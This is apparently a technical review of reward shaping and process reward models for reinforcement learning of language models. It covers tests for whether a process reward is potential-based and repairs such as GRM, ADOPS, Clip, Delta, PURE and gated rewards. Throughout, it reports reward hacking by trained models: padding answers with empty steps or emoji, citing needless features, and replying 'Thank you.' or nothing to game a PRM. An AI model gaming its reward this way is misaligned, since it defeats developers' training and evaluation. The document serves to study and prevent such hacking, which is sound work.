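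Testing a sample of moves can put an upper bound on how common misfits are, but only among moves drawn in the same way. If a candidate potential fits 3,000 new, independently drawn moves, we can be 95% confident that it misfits fewer than 0.1% of such moves. Training changes which moves the agent makes. Gleave and colleagues measure this change with a factor K. For any move at any time step, K is at least the probability that the trained policy makes that move then, divided by the move's share of the sample. If B→C makes up 0.1% of the sample and the trained agent always makes it on its second step, K is at least 1,000. Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling broadly, for instance with random actions. Random tokens rarely form a solution, so for a language model the designer would need to sample from several models and add texts written to exploit the reward.

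### Fitting a potential

For the regression test, we represent Φ by a neural network and train it to minimize the average of

[F(s, s′) − (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))]²

over the recorded moves, with Φ(s′) fixed at 0 wherever an episode ends. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the *residual*, the part of the shaping reward that the potential doesn't explain. We then calculate the residuals on moves that the network did not train on. This precaution is necessary because a network that memorizes a separate value for every state can fit almost any reward if the recorded runs never cross.

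Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used a similar fit to make learned rewards easier to read. They searched for the potential-based term that, when added to a reward, left it as simple as possible. On a 10-by-10 grid, they disguised a reward of 1 at the goal with either distance-based or random potentials, and the fit recovered something close to the original each time. With rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between runs, the result still looked noisy. They concluded that those models had not simply learned a validly shaped version of the true reward.

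A large residual can also mean that the network is too small or was trained too briefly. In Mountain Car, Jenner and Gleave tested for this by applying the fit to shaped versions of the true reward. It returned clean, simple rewards, so the noise left in the learned rewards was probably in the rewards themselves. A designer can run the same test with a made-up potential of similar complexity. To get a firm counterexample, the designer still has to take the moves with the largest residuals and find two routes with different totals. This is easy in a simulator that can return to a chosen state.

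The average residual can hide a serious fault. Suppose B→C and C→A each make up one recorded move in 1,000. The least-squares fit to the progress bonus then leaves residuals of about 0.45 and 0.40 on these two moves and almost none elsewhere. The root-mean-square residual is only 0.019, although an agent starting at A can gain 2.69 from the loop. Jenner and Gleave minimized absolute values instead of squares, which tends to concentrate the misfit on fewer moves. Here that would leave a residual of 0.81 on B→C and none on C→A, which would identify the move where the agent turns away from the goal.

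The regression needs rewards only for moves that happened, which is an advantage over the reward distance EPIC, whose averages also cover moves outside the sample. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that when some of those moves are missing, part of the potential no longer cancels. If the designer uses the learned model to fill in their rewards, it has to score moves unlike its training data, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the model's values for such moves are inaccurate.

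For text with γ = 1, Φ(s) has to equal minus the process reward still to come, because the potential is 0 at the end. Fitting Φ by regression therefore means predicting that remaining reward from the text so far. If that reward depends on what the model writes next, no network can predict it exactly.

### Comparing completions of one prompt

The completion test checks the same property without training anything. With γ = 1, a potential-based process reward that meets the terminal condition adds up to −Φ(prompt) for every completion. The designer collects several completions of the same prompt, sums each one's process rewards, including anything the training program subtracts at the end, and compares the totals.

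Many published reward formulas fail this test, and a hand calculation is enough to show it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the return from a PRM as a discounted sum of step scores, where each score estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer. With γ = 1, a correct solution whose four steps score 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 gets a total of 3.1. A wrong solution with eleven steps at 0.5 and a last step at 0 gets 5.5. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for the correct answer raises the correct solution's total only to 4.1.

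The choice of completions matters more than their number. A model that has not yet trained on the reward rarely writes completions that exploit it, so the designer should also edit some by hand. Useful edits include splitting one step into four, repeating a sentence, restating the question, stopping before the answer, and appending an easy problem with its solution. Comparing the rewards for a flawed solution and a padded copy of it would have been enough to reveal the problem with the step-average reward that Rahman and colleagues tried.

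Differences in total process reward are harmless if they are only a positive multiple of the differences in outcome reward, as when the process reward is the change in a prover's chance of success. The designer should therefore compare totals separately among correct completions and among wrong ones, then check that correct completions don't have lower totals than wrong ones.

The spread of the totals also shows how serious a failure is. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all totals for a prompt lie less than 1 apart, every correct completion still earns more in total than every wrong one. But the true spread may be larger than the spread in a sample, because unsampled completions may have more extreme totals.

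### Training a probe policy

To search for behavior that earns extreme process reward, the designer trains a probe policy, usually a small one, on that reward alone and plots its return. With a true potential, every policy gets the same return, so the probe's average return can't rise, however long it trains. A clear rise shows that the process reward isn't a true potential, and the trained probe's behavior shows how the agent would exploit the reward.

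In the four-state task, an agent that chooses at random at B earns an average of 1.57 from the progress bonus. Training raises this to 3.69, as the agent learns to loop. With the potential-based reward from the earlier table, its return is 0 both before and after training.

To match the theorem, the designer must measure with the training discount factor, the same mix of starting states throughout, and unnormalized rewards, and must include the final step of each run. If recording stops while the potential is still high, the return can rise even under a true potential, because the agent learns to reach high-potential states before the cutoff.

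A flat curve is much weaker evidence than a rising one, because a small probe may lack the skill to find an exploit that a stronger model would find easily. Gleave and colleagues object to judging a reward by training a policy on it, because training takes a lot of compute and can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. The result of such a test also applies only to the environment used.

A rise in the process reward can be harmless. If its total is the outcome reward minus a constant, it should go up as the agent improves. The designer should therefore record the outcome reward too, even though the probe doesn't train on it. If the process reward rises while the outcome reward stays flat or falls, the probe has found a way to collect process reward without improving the outcome.

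### What a small residual can cost

A learned reward will almost never fit a potential exactly, so we need to know how much misfit is acceptable. Suppose the residual on every reachable move lies between −ε and ε. The discounted residuals of an endless run then sum to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) in absolute value.

Let π\* be the best policy for the task and π̂ the best policy for the shaped reward. Write E(π) for the average discounted total of the residuals under a policy π. Since π̂ is at least as good as π\* under the shaped reward,

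J(π̂) + E(π̂) ≥ J(π\*) + E(π\*).

The potential's contribution, −Φ(s₀), is the same on both sides and has cancelled. Rearranging gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ E(π̂) − E(π\*) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The misfit can reduce task return by at most this amount. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proves a more general bound on the return lost by following the best policy for one reward when the true reward is different.

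With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require every residual to be below 0.0005, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

Independent random errors would partly cancel. If each residual were 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, the discounted total over a long run would typically be only about 0.07. But training steers the agent towards moves with positive residuals. Suppose it can stand still in a state where the residual is 0.01. Waiting there forever earns 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 in excess reward, while reaching the goal in 20 steps earns 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, so the agent does better by waiting if there are no other residuals. The bound is loose in many tasks, but a residual this small can still reverse the agent's choice.

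The bound also requires the largest residual over all reachable moves, and a sample gives only the largest one recorded. Gleave and colleagues account for incomplete coverage in a bound of their own, which limits the lost return to

16K × (size of the reward) × (EPIC distance)/(1 − γ).

For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and uniform sampling, K can be as large as 100² × 4 = 40,000. With γ = 0.99, the loss could then be up to 64 million times the product of the reward's size and the distance. More fundamentally, Skalse and colleagues, who proposed STARC as an alternative, prove that EPIC does not bound the loss relative to the amount of reward available, which is what matters in practice.

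### Scoring a verifier before training

Other checks test whether a reward scores the agent's work correctly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly.

A language model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination, which gave 124,416 possible combinations. This was few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features. The exact reward was an F1 score that compared the features cited in the explanation with these sets, with penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

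They then built worse versions of this reward, called *degraded verifiers*. One checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision. Another, the *sufficiency proxy*, checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. A sufficient set stays sufficient when unnecessary features are added, so this verifier can't detect padding.

Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues scored prepared explanations for 60 requests. Some were faithful, while others left out reasons, cited every feature or cited only irrelevant ones. The *selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half, and is 0.5 for a verifier that chooses at random.

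They next trained a four-billion-parameter model on each verifier for 150 steps. Its true reward on new rules started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, each comes from a separate run.

| Reward used in training | Selection error before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
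| Share of necessary features cited | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Exact reward, 15% errors in reading citations | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact reward, 5% errors in reading citations | 0.043 | 0.821 |

In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features. One late explanation cited eight when three were enough and received a perfect proxy score. The explanations became slightly shorter over the same period, so a check on length would have missed the extra citations.

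The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less harm. Nearly every attempt gave the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore multiplied the selection error by the share of steps that produced an update. For a given value of this product, verifiers that scored too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. However, they fitted this relationship after the runs had finished, and it predicted only about half of the actual damage from the decision-only verifier.

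The experiment was repeated in ten runs with new training code, two models and several other settings. The sufficiency proxy did damage in all ten, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage was smaller than in the original runs, which had lost 0.218 compared with training on the exact reward. The new runs lost between 0.017 and 0.096. The original formula had predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first new run, which lost 0.084. Differences in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and length of training did not explain the gap.

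The model's starting skill did affect the damage. In one model, more preparation before reinforcement learning raised the damage from 0.017, which was within the noise, to 0.087. A weak probe policy may therefore fail to exploit a reward that a more skilled model would.

Training on nine real access policies, with five others held out for testing, produced no measurable damage because the task was so easy that there was little to learn. The selection errors were similar to those elsewhere, at 0.488 for the decision-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency proxy. The evidence therefore supports using selection error as a warning sign, but not to predict how much true reward a model will lose.

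### Tev's admission gates

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, checked progress rewards for much longer tasks, such as repairing a company's damaged sales database. They built each of their 1,170 training environments by generating a complete, correct solution and then corrupting the files the agent receives. A program can therefore compare the agent's files with the correct ones after every turn.

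The progress score Φ is a weighted sum over checkable parts of the work. Each part gets the lowest of its own score and the scores of all the parts it depends on. Suppose three parts have weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, each depends on the one before, and their separate scores are 1, 0.2 and 1. The last part then counts as only 0.2, so Φ is 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.44 instead of 0.76. An agent therefore can't earn much by producing a correct-looking summary of a faulty table.

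An environment enters the collection only if it passes eight automatic gates. One gate tests 14 ways of gaming the task, including empty output, copied input and attempts to read hidden files. All 14 must score zero with both the progress program and the pass/fail program. Another gate requires Φ to rise to 1 along a reference solution, to stay strictly between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, and to fall when the agent destroys something correct. The progress and pass/fail programs must also share no code, so that an error in one does not carry over to the other.

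The reward for each turn is λ times the change in Φ, with λ = 0.25, and a passing submission earns another 1. Since Φ starts at 0, the total for an attempt that ends in state s_T is

reward = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + λΦ(s_T).

Φ depends only on the files, so the order of the agent's work doesn't change the total, and undoing and redoing a step gains nothing. But λΦ(s_T) remains in the reward at the end, which violates the terminal condition.

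Hu and colleagues deliberately leave the final potential nonzero. If it were zero, all failed attempts at a task would have the same total reward, and comparing them would provide no signal for group-based training. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and groups of eight, every attempt fails in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of groups. In one test, they ran 24 groups of eight on a database task, and none of the 192 attempts earned the reward for passing, but the final potentials still differed within every group.

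The order of single attempts at the top survives. A passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no amount of partial progress can outweigh a pass. Policies that sometimes pass and sometimes fail can still change places:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 10% | 20% |
| Average Φ when it fails | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average outcome reward | 0.10 | 0.20 |
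| Average reward with λΦ(s_T) | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Training favours X, although Y passes twice as often. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than λ/(1 + λ), which is 20 percentage points here. This margin is narrow for an agent that usually succeeds, but the untrained 27-billion-parameter model passed only about 3% of the time on these tasks, so nearly all the early differences between policies fall within it.

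The evidence that the reward helps is encouraging but limited. A nine-billion-parameter model solved two of 18 test tasks within five attempts after training with the progress reward, and one after training on passes alone. Its average score rose from 0.25 to 0.29. The average was also 0.29 when training rewarded the level of Φ at every turn instead of its change, but more attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. This fits the theory, since an agent that collects Φ every turn has less reason to finish.

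### Form, accuracy and exploit resistance

A signal can pass a test for the potential form and fail a test for accuracy, or the reverse. A process reward that meets the terminal condition gives every completion of a prompt the same total, so every comparison is a tie and its selection error is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. A perfectly accurate verifier has a selection error of 0, but it fails the completion test because its totals differ between good and bad completions. The designer should therefore test the added process reward for its form and the outcome reward for its accuracy.

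| Check | Potential form | Accuracy or exploit resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals of a fitted potential | Yes, on the sampled moves | No |
| Totals across completions | Yes, including the terminal condition | No |
| Probe policy | Yes, if its return rises | Can reveal an exploit |
| Selection error | No | Accuracy of rankings |
| Tev's 14 gaming probes | No | Resistance to known exploits |
| Tev's progress gate | Only that lost progress lowers Φ | Accuracy along a reference solution |

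Tev's progress reward is a change in Φ by construction, so its gates only needed to test whether Φ itself is trustworthy. This matters more than usual because the final value of Φ stays in the reward. Fourteen fixed probes can't cover everything an agent might try over dozens of turns, so a probe policy trained on Φ alone would be a natural addition. Its return should rise whether or not it does the work, so the files it produces would need to be checked.

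Outcome rewards need the same scrutiny, since a potential preserves any faults in them. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Rajan's (2026) audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, in which Rajan found that 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect repair.

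## Repairing a process reward that fails the check

A designer whose process reward fails these checks can convert it into a form that does not change the best policy, or give up that guarantee and limit how much an agent can gain by exploiting the reward.

### Learning a potential from advice

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward into a difference of potentials. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains the method and proves that it can still change the best policy.

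The designer starts with some advice, a reward X(s, a) for actions that seem good. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a second table, Φ(s, a), from the same advice with the sign reversed. Once this table has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −X(s, a) + γ × average of Φ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Rearranging the equation shows that this equals X(s, a) on average, so the agent ends up receiving the original advice.

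Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy stays the same if every entry of Φ starts at zero. The shaping rewards do telescope, but from time t onwards they leave −Φₜ(s, a), the current entry for the action the agent has just chosen. This amount can differ between actions, whereas a potential that depends only on the state leaves the same amount for every action. Starting every entry at zero removes the difference only for the agent's first choice.

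When the advice is the progress bonus from the four-state task, an agent that loops learns entries of 0 for going from B to G and −2.99 for going from B to C. The shaped values are then 2 for the goal and 2.99 for the loop, the same as with the unconverted bonus.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back to the Q-values before each choice solved this, but then good advice made the agent slower than no advice. When the advice is always positive, Φ keeps falling as the agent learns it, so the correction takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards added.

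Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the rewards alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and the agent can correct any errors the advice caused. With good advice, PIES learned faster than an unaided agent on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. But the best schedule depends on the quality of the advice, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance. On the small grid, it worked best to fade good advice over 50 episodes and bad advice over five.

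Fading also assumes that the agent can eventually manage without the shaping reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. With PIES, the agent did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

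### Taking the bonus back later

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduces PBIM, which gives the agent each bonus as usual and subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. This is the terminal condition for a running total, with discounting added. If the agent received a bonus of F at k steps before the last one, the last step has to subtract F/γᵏ for the two amounts to cancel in the discounted return.

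From any point in the episode, the sum of the remaining shaping rewards then equals the negative of the bonuses collected so far, adjusted for discounting. The agent's next action can't change the bonuses it has already collected, so it can't change this sum. The argument requires that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after earning it.

Their more general method, *generalized reward matching* (GRM), lets the designer choose when to take each bonus back. The designer has to subtract every bonus exactly once in total, and never before the agent has received it. With a delay of one step, the shaping reward becomes

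Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ.

In the four-state task, the agent then gets 1 for moving from A to B and −1/0.9 = −1.11 for whichever move it makes next. Going to the goal and going around the loop both return 0. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers exactly the potential-based rewards that preserve the best policy, if the potential may depend on the agent's whole history.

The tests of these methods used MiniGrid's key-and-door puzzle, with a limit of 640 steps per episode and a reward of 1 at the goal. In the hardest setting, the nth visit to a position in an episode earned a bonus of 0.025/n, and the discount factor γ was 0.995. Delaying the goal by one step lowers the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, but the fourth visit to a position still earns 0.00625, so the plain bonus gives the agent an incentive to delay.

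| Reward | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps to converge |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Plain bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Bonus taken back at the end (PBIM) | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Bonus taken back after 10 steps (GRM) | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| Bonus taken back after 1 step (GRM) | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

In the last three rows, Forbes and colleagues also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without this subtraction, PBIM rewards nearly every step and heavily penalizes the last one, and in this setting the agent never learned the task.

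A bonus helps even though the agent later has to give it all back. Forbes and colleagues explain that the agent takes time to learn about the deduction, and the bonus guides it until then.

The deduction becomes a problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 23,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with PBIM never scored a point, though *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports only one run of each version. GRM with a one-step delay avoids such large penalties but still scored lower than the plain bonus. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, so the deduction doesn't grow there.

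### Correcting only the harmful part

All these conversions remove the entire bonus from the total, even where it does no harm. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* introduces a method, ADOPS, that changes the bonus only where it would reverse the order of two actions. If an action is worse for the task but the bonus makes it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If the bonus makes a good action look worse than it is, ADOPS raises the bonus.

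At B in the four-state task, the progress bonus raises the value of taking one lap before the goal from 1.46 to 2.27, which is more than the value of 2 for going straight to the goal. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.27, so the lap is worth just under 2. The agent keeps about two-thirds of the bonus, whereas a potential-based conversion would cancel all of it.

This calculation uses the true values, which the agent doesn't have. In practice, ADOPS uses two sets of estimates under the current policy, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. The proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would make it clearly better.

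In Montezuma's Revenge, three versions of ADOPS beat PBIM, GRM and PIES. Only one beat the plain bonus by a statistically significant margin. It phased the correction in gradually, because the estimates are poor early in training. This is good evidence that a partial correction can work where a full one fails, but it comes from a single game.

### Repairs tested on written solutions

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted GRM and ADOPS to PRMs. They analysed about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from the VersaPRM dataset, which labels each line of a solution 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. They did not train a model. For each solution, they summed the line labels, added an outcome reward of 1 if the answer was correct, and then checked which solutions had the highest total for their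 question.

In the table, a false positive is a wrong solution that shares the highest total, and a false negative is a correct solution that falls below it. Delta is an older repair that uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward.

| Process reward | All solutions with the highest total | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 10.6% | 3.2% | 44.8% |
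| Delta | 65.1% | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |

With the original labels, about 30% of the solutions with the highest total were wrong. The 44.8% false-negative rate is less alarming than it looks because a correct solution with five good lines gets a lower total than a correct one with eight. Part of that rate therefore reflects pressure to write longer solutions rather than to give wrong answers.

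GRM's zeros follow from simple algebra. This version assumes γ = 1 and subtracts the average score of the solution, F̄, from each step's score. For a solution with n steps, the process rewards add up to

(F₁ − F̄) + (F₂ − F̄) + … + (Fₙ − F̄) = nF̄ − nF̄ = 0.

Only the outcome reward is left in the total, so the result would be the same for any dataset. The zeros for ADOPS are also guaranteed, because its formula checks whether the answer is correct, raises every correct solution to the total of the best correct one and keeps every wrong solution below that.

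Subtracting the average score keeps information about which steps were better than others. Scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, so the third step still scores lowest. But if all steps have the same score, they all become zero, so a solution with only good steps and one with only poor steps both get no process reward.

The effect on training depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If every step gets the solution's total as credit, the process reward has no effect, and the model might as well train on outcomes alone. If each step gets the rewards from that step onwards, the process reward does have an effect, but the guarantee about totals no longer covers single choices. Take ten lines whose labels cancel, followed by a last line that gives the answer:

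| Last line | Total for the solution | Credit for the last line |
|---|---|---|
| Good label, wrong answer | 0 | 1 − 1/11 = 0.91 |
| Poor label, correct answer | 1 | −1 + 1/11 + 1 = 0.09 |

The update favours the wrong answer even though the correct one has the higher total. The last line raises the average, which lowers the rewards of the ten earlier lines, and the last line's credit doesn't include those rewards.

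PBIM avoids this problem because the amount it still has to subtract depends only on the text so far. For the same reason, PBIM, like the baseline version of PRIME, doesn't change the average direction of the update. It could still help a learner that takes time to discover the deduction, like the agent in the key puzzle, but a method that compares the totals of finished solutions includes the deduction from the start. A designer who wants the process reward to teach a language model something the outcome doesn't will usually have to accept weaker protection.

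### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed two early repairs of this weaker kind in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, adding a PRM's score for each step to the outcome reward. The model learned to add short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. One such response received a total reward of 146.

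Their first repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

An extra step can then never raise the total reward, and a poor step lowers it. Delta instead rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the outcome reward covers it. The process rewards telescope, so they sum to the first step's score however long the solution is.

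The table shows accuracy on a standard set of competition problems, MATH. The model solved 24.9% of them before training.

| Process reward added to the outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.58% |
| Raw PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Clip | 30.30% |
| Delta | 30.68% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the best combination was only 0.86 percentage points better than using no PRM. Two simpler repairs, a fixed penalty per step and a reward normalized for length, could still give some forms of repetition a higher reward than a correct solution.

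Under Clip, the model can still increase its reward by avoiding difficult steps. The highest possible process total is zero, and any solution without a low-scoring step reaches it. The model can avoid the penalty for a low-scoring hard step by skipping it or by merging it with an easy step that raises its score.

With Delta, the remaining process reward from any step onwards equals that step's own score, which depends on what the model has just written. A model can therefore raise its process total by opening with something safe, such as a restatement of the question, and the same problem recurs at later steps. Behboudian and colleagues found the same flaw in the conversion from 2015. Gao and colleagues gave the PRM score a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. With those weights, a step that scores 0.98 and leads to a correct answer 40% of the time is worth 0.98 + 2 = 2.98, while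 a step that scores 0.4 and succeeds 50% of the time is worth 0.4 + 2.5 = 2.9.

Delta's 13.5% of false positives in the VersaPRM data probably overstates this danger. A correct solution with a good first line has a total of 2, which no wrong solution can reach. A wrong solution can therefore rank first only if every correct solution starts with a poor line or no solution is correct. Since only 0.6% of the solutions were false negatives, many of the false positives must come from questions that no solution answered correctly.

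### Counting only the worst step

Adding up step scores lets many easy steps outweigh one serious mistake. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) propose PURE, a method that uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. They took the idea from how researchers use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, often scoring each solution by its worst step.

If four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.6, the sum is 1.6 and the minimum is −0.5. Adding ten restatements that score 0.8 each raises the sum to 9.6 and leaves the minimum at −0.5. PURE gives this minimum as credit to every step up to and including the worst one, and gives nothing to the steps after it. To fit this into ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score rᵢ by a weight,

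e^(−rᵢ/T) / [e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)],

and add up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

They trained a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. With sums, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for much longer:

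| Reward | Average on five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| PRM with minimum | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| PRM with minimum, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the run without one. The final advantage of the combined reward is less certain, because in this model it came almost entirely from one competition set, AMC23 (last column). But the combined reward also had the highest average for two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

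The minimum delays reward hacking rather than suppressing it, contrary to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The table gives each run's best checkpoint, but at step 270 of the PRM-only run, correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores such a line highly because it reads from left to right and can't take into account that no solution follows. The minimum favors these replies because further steps can lower it but never raise it.

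*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures with newer PRMs. A model trained with a PRM that had learned from human labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical replies. When the PRM had been trained without such labels, hacking began much later, and the model then wrote a single step and stopped.

Adding known answers fixed the empty replies but did not remove every exploit. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed at step 365, over just five updates. The model had begun to write long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer, and the answer checker accepted them.

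### Paying only for successful attempts

A designer can also withhold the process reward whenever the final result is wrong. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, do this for programming, with a method that they first released as Posterior-GRPO. Their reward is

format + outcome + outcome × process.

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the process reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the written reasoning. A correctly formatted program that passes all its tests gets between 2 and 3, and one that fails gets 1, so good-looking reasoning can't make up for a failure.

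A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% on several programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on outcomes and format, and 58.5% with the gated process reward. Without the gate, the process reward rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while the model's programs stopped improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one.

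These gains came even though the reward model was not very accurate. It picked the better of two explanations in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The gate probably made the reward model's errors less harmful, since they could only change the ranking of programs that already worked. The gated reward also gives GRPO something to compare when every attempt at a problem succeeds.

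The gate protects the order of single attempts but not the order of policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 50% | 60% |
| Average process reward when it passes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average outcome plus process reward | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Training favours X, although Y passes more often. In the extreme case, a policy could win even though another passes almost twice as often.

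On problems it already solves, a model can also learn to write whatever the reward model scores highly. The critique-writing model that learned to repeat itself was trained with the same kind of gate. The gate also lets flawed reasoning earn a process reward when the program passes its tests by luck. Fan and colleagues found solutions with flawed reasoning that passed all their tests.

### Doing without process rewards

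Some developers have concluded that process rewards are not worth the complexity that all these repairs add. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero using only fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons for abandoning PRMs early on. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek's researchers also concluded that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining the PRM complicates the whole process.

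The experiments described so far support much of this. Models have split and merged steps to raise their scores, and even PURE's PRM eventually rewarded empty replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a model exploited a reward model for helpfulness and became worse at complex reasoning.

Outcome training may even give a model some of the ability to judge steps that a PRM is supposed to provide. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that R1 and another model trained by reinforcement learning judged the steps of mathematical solutions better than models trained as PRMs. Such a model could help choose among finished solutions without anyone labeling steps. But its judgments of its own work were still imprecise, so they might not be a safe training reward.

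The main objection to dropping process rewards is that a model learns nothing from outcome rewards until it succeeds. In the key puzzle, the agent with only the task reward was still using nearly all of its 640 allowed steps after ten million steps of training, while the agents trained with GRM finished in fewer than 40. In Tev's database test, none of the 192 attempts passed, so with an outcome reward alone they would all have received the same reward, and GRPO would have had nothing to compare. The objection still applies despite DeepSeek's success, because DeepSeek began with a strong base model that could already solve some of its training problems.

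Gating doesn't help in such cases either, because it gives no reward when every attempt fails. Subtracting the average step score doesn't help a method that compares totals, because all failed attempts still get the same total. Clip, Delta and PURE distinguish between failed attempts, but they can also reward steps that look good but don't bring the attempt closer to success. So the repairs that best protect the outcome are the least useful on the hardest tasks.

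DeepSeek's objections are weaker when a program can check the intermediate work. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to write web applications, treats each line of code as a step and penalizes lines partly based on errors reported by the compiler and a style checker. This makes steps easy to define, and these tools don't need retraining as the model changes. But a language model also judges the code, so part of the reward remains open to the kind of exploitation that led DeepSeek to drop PRMs.
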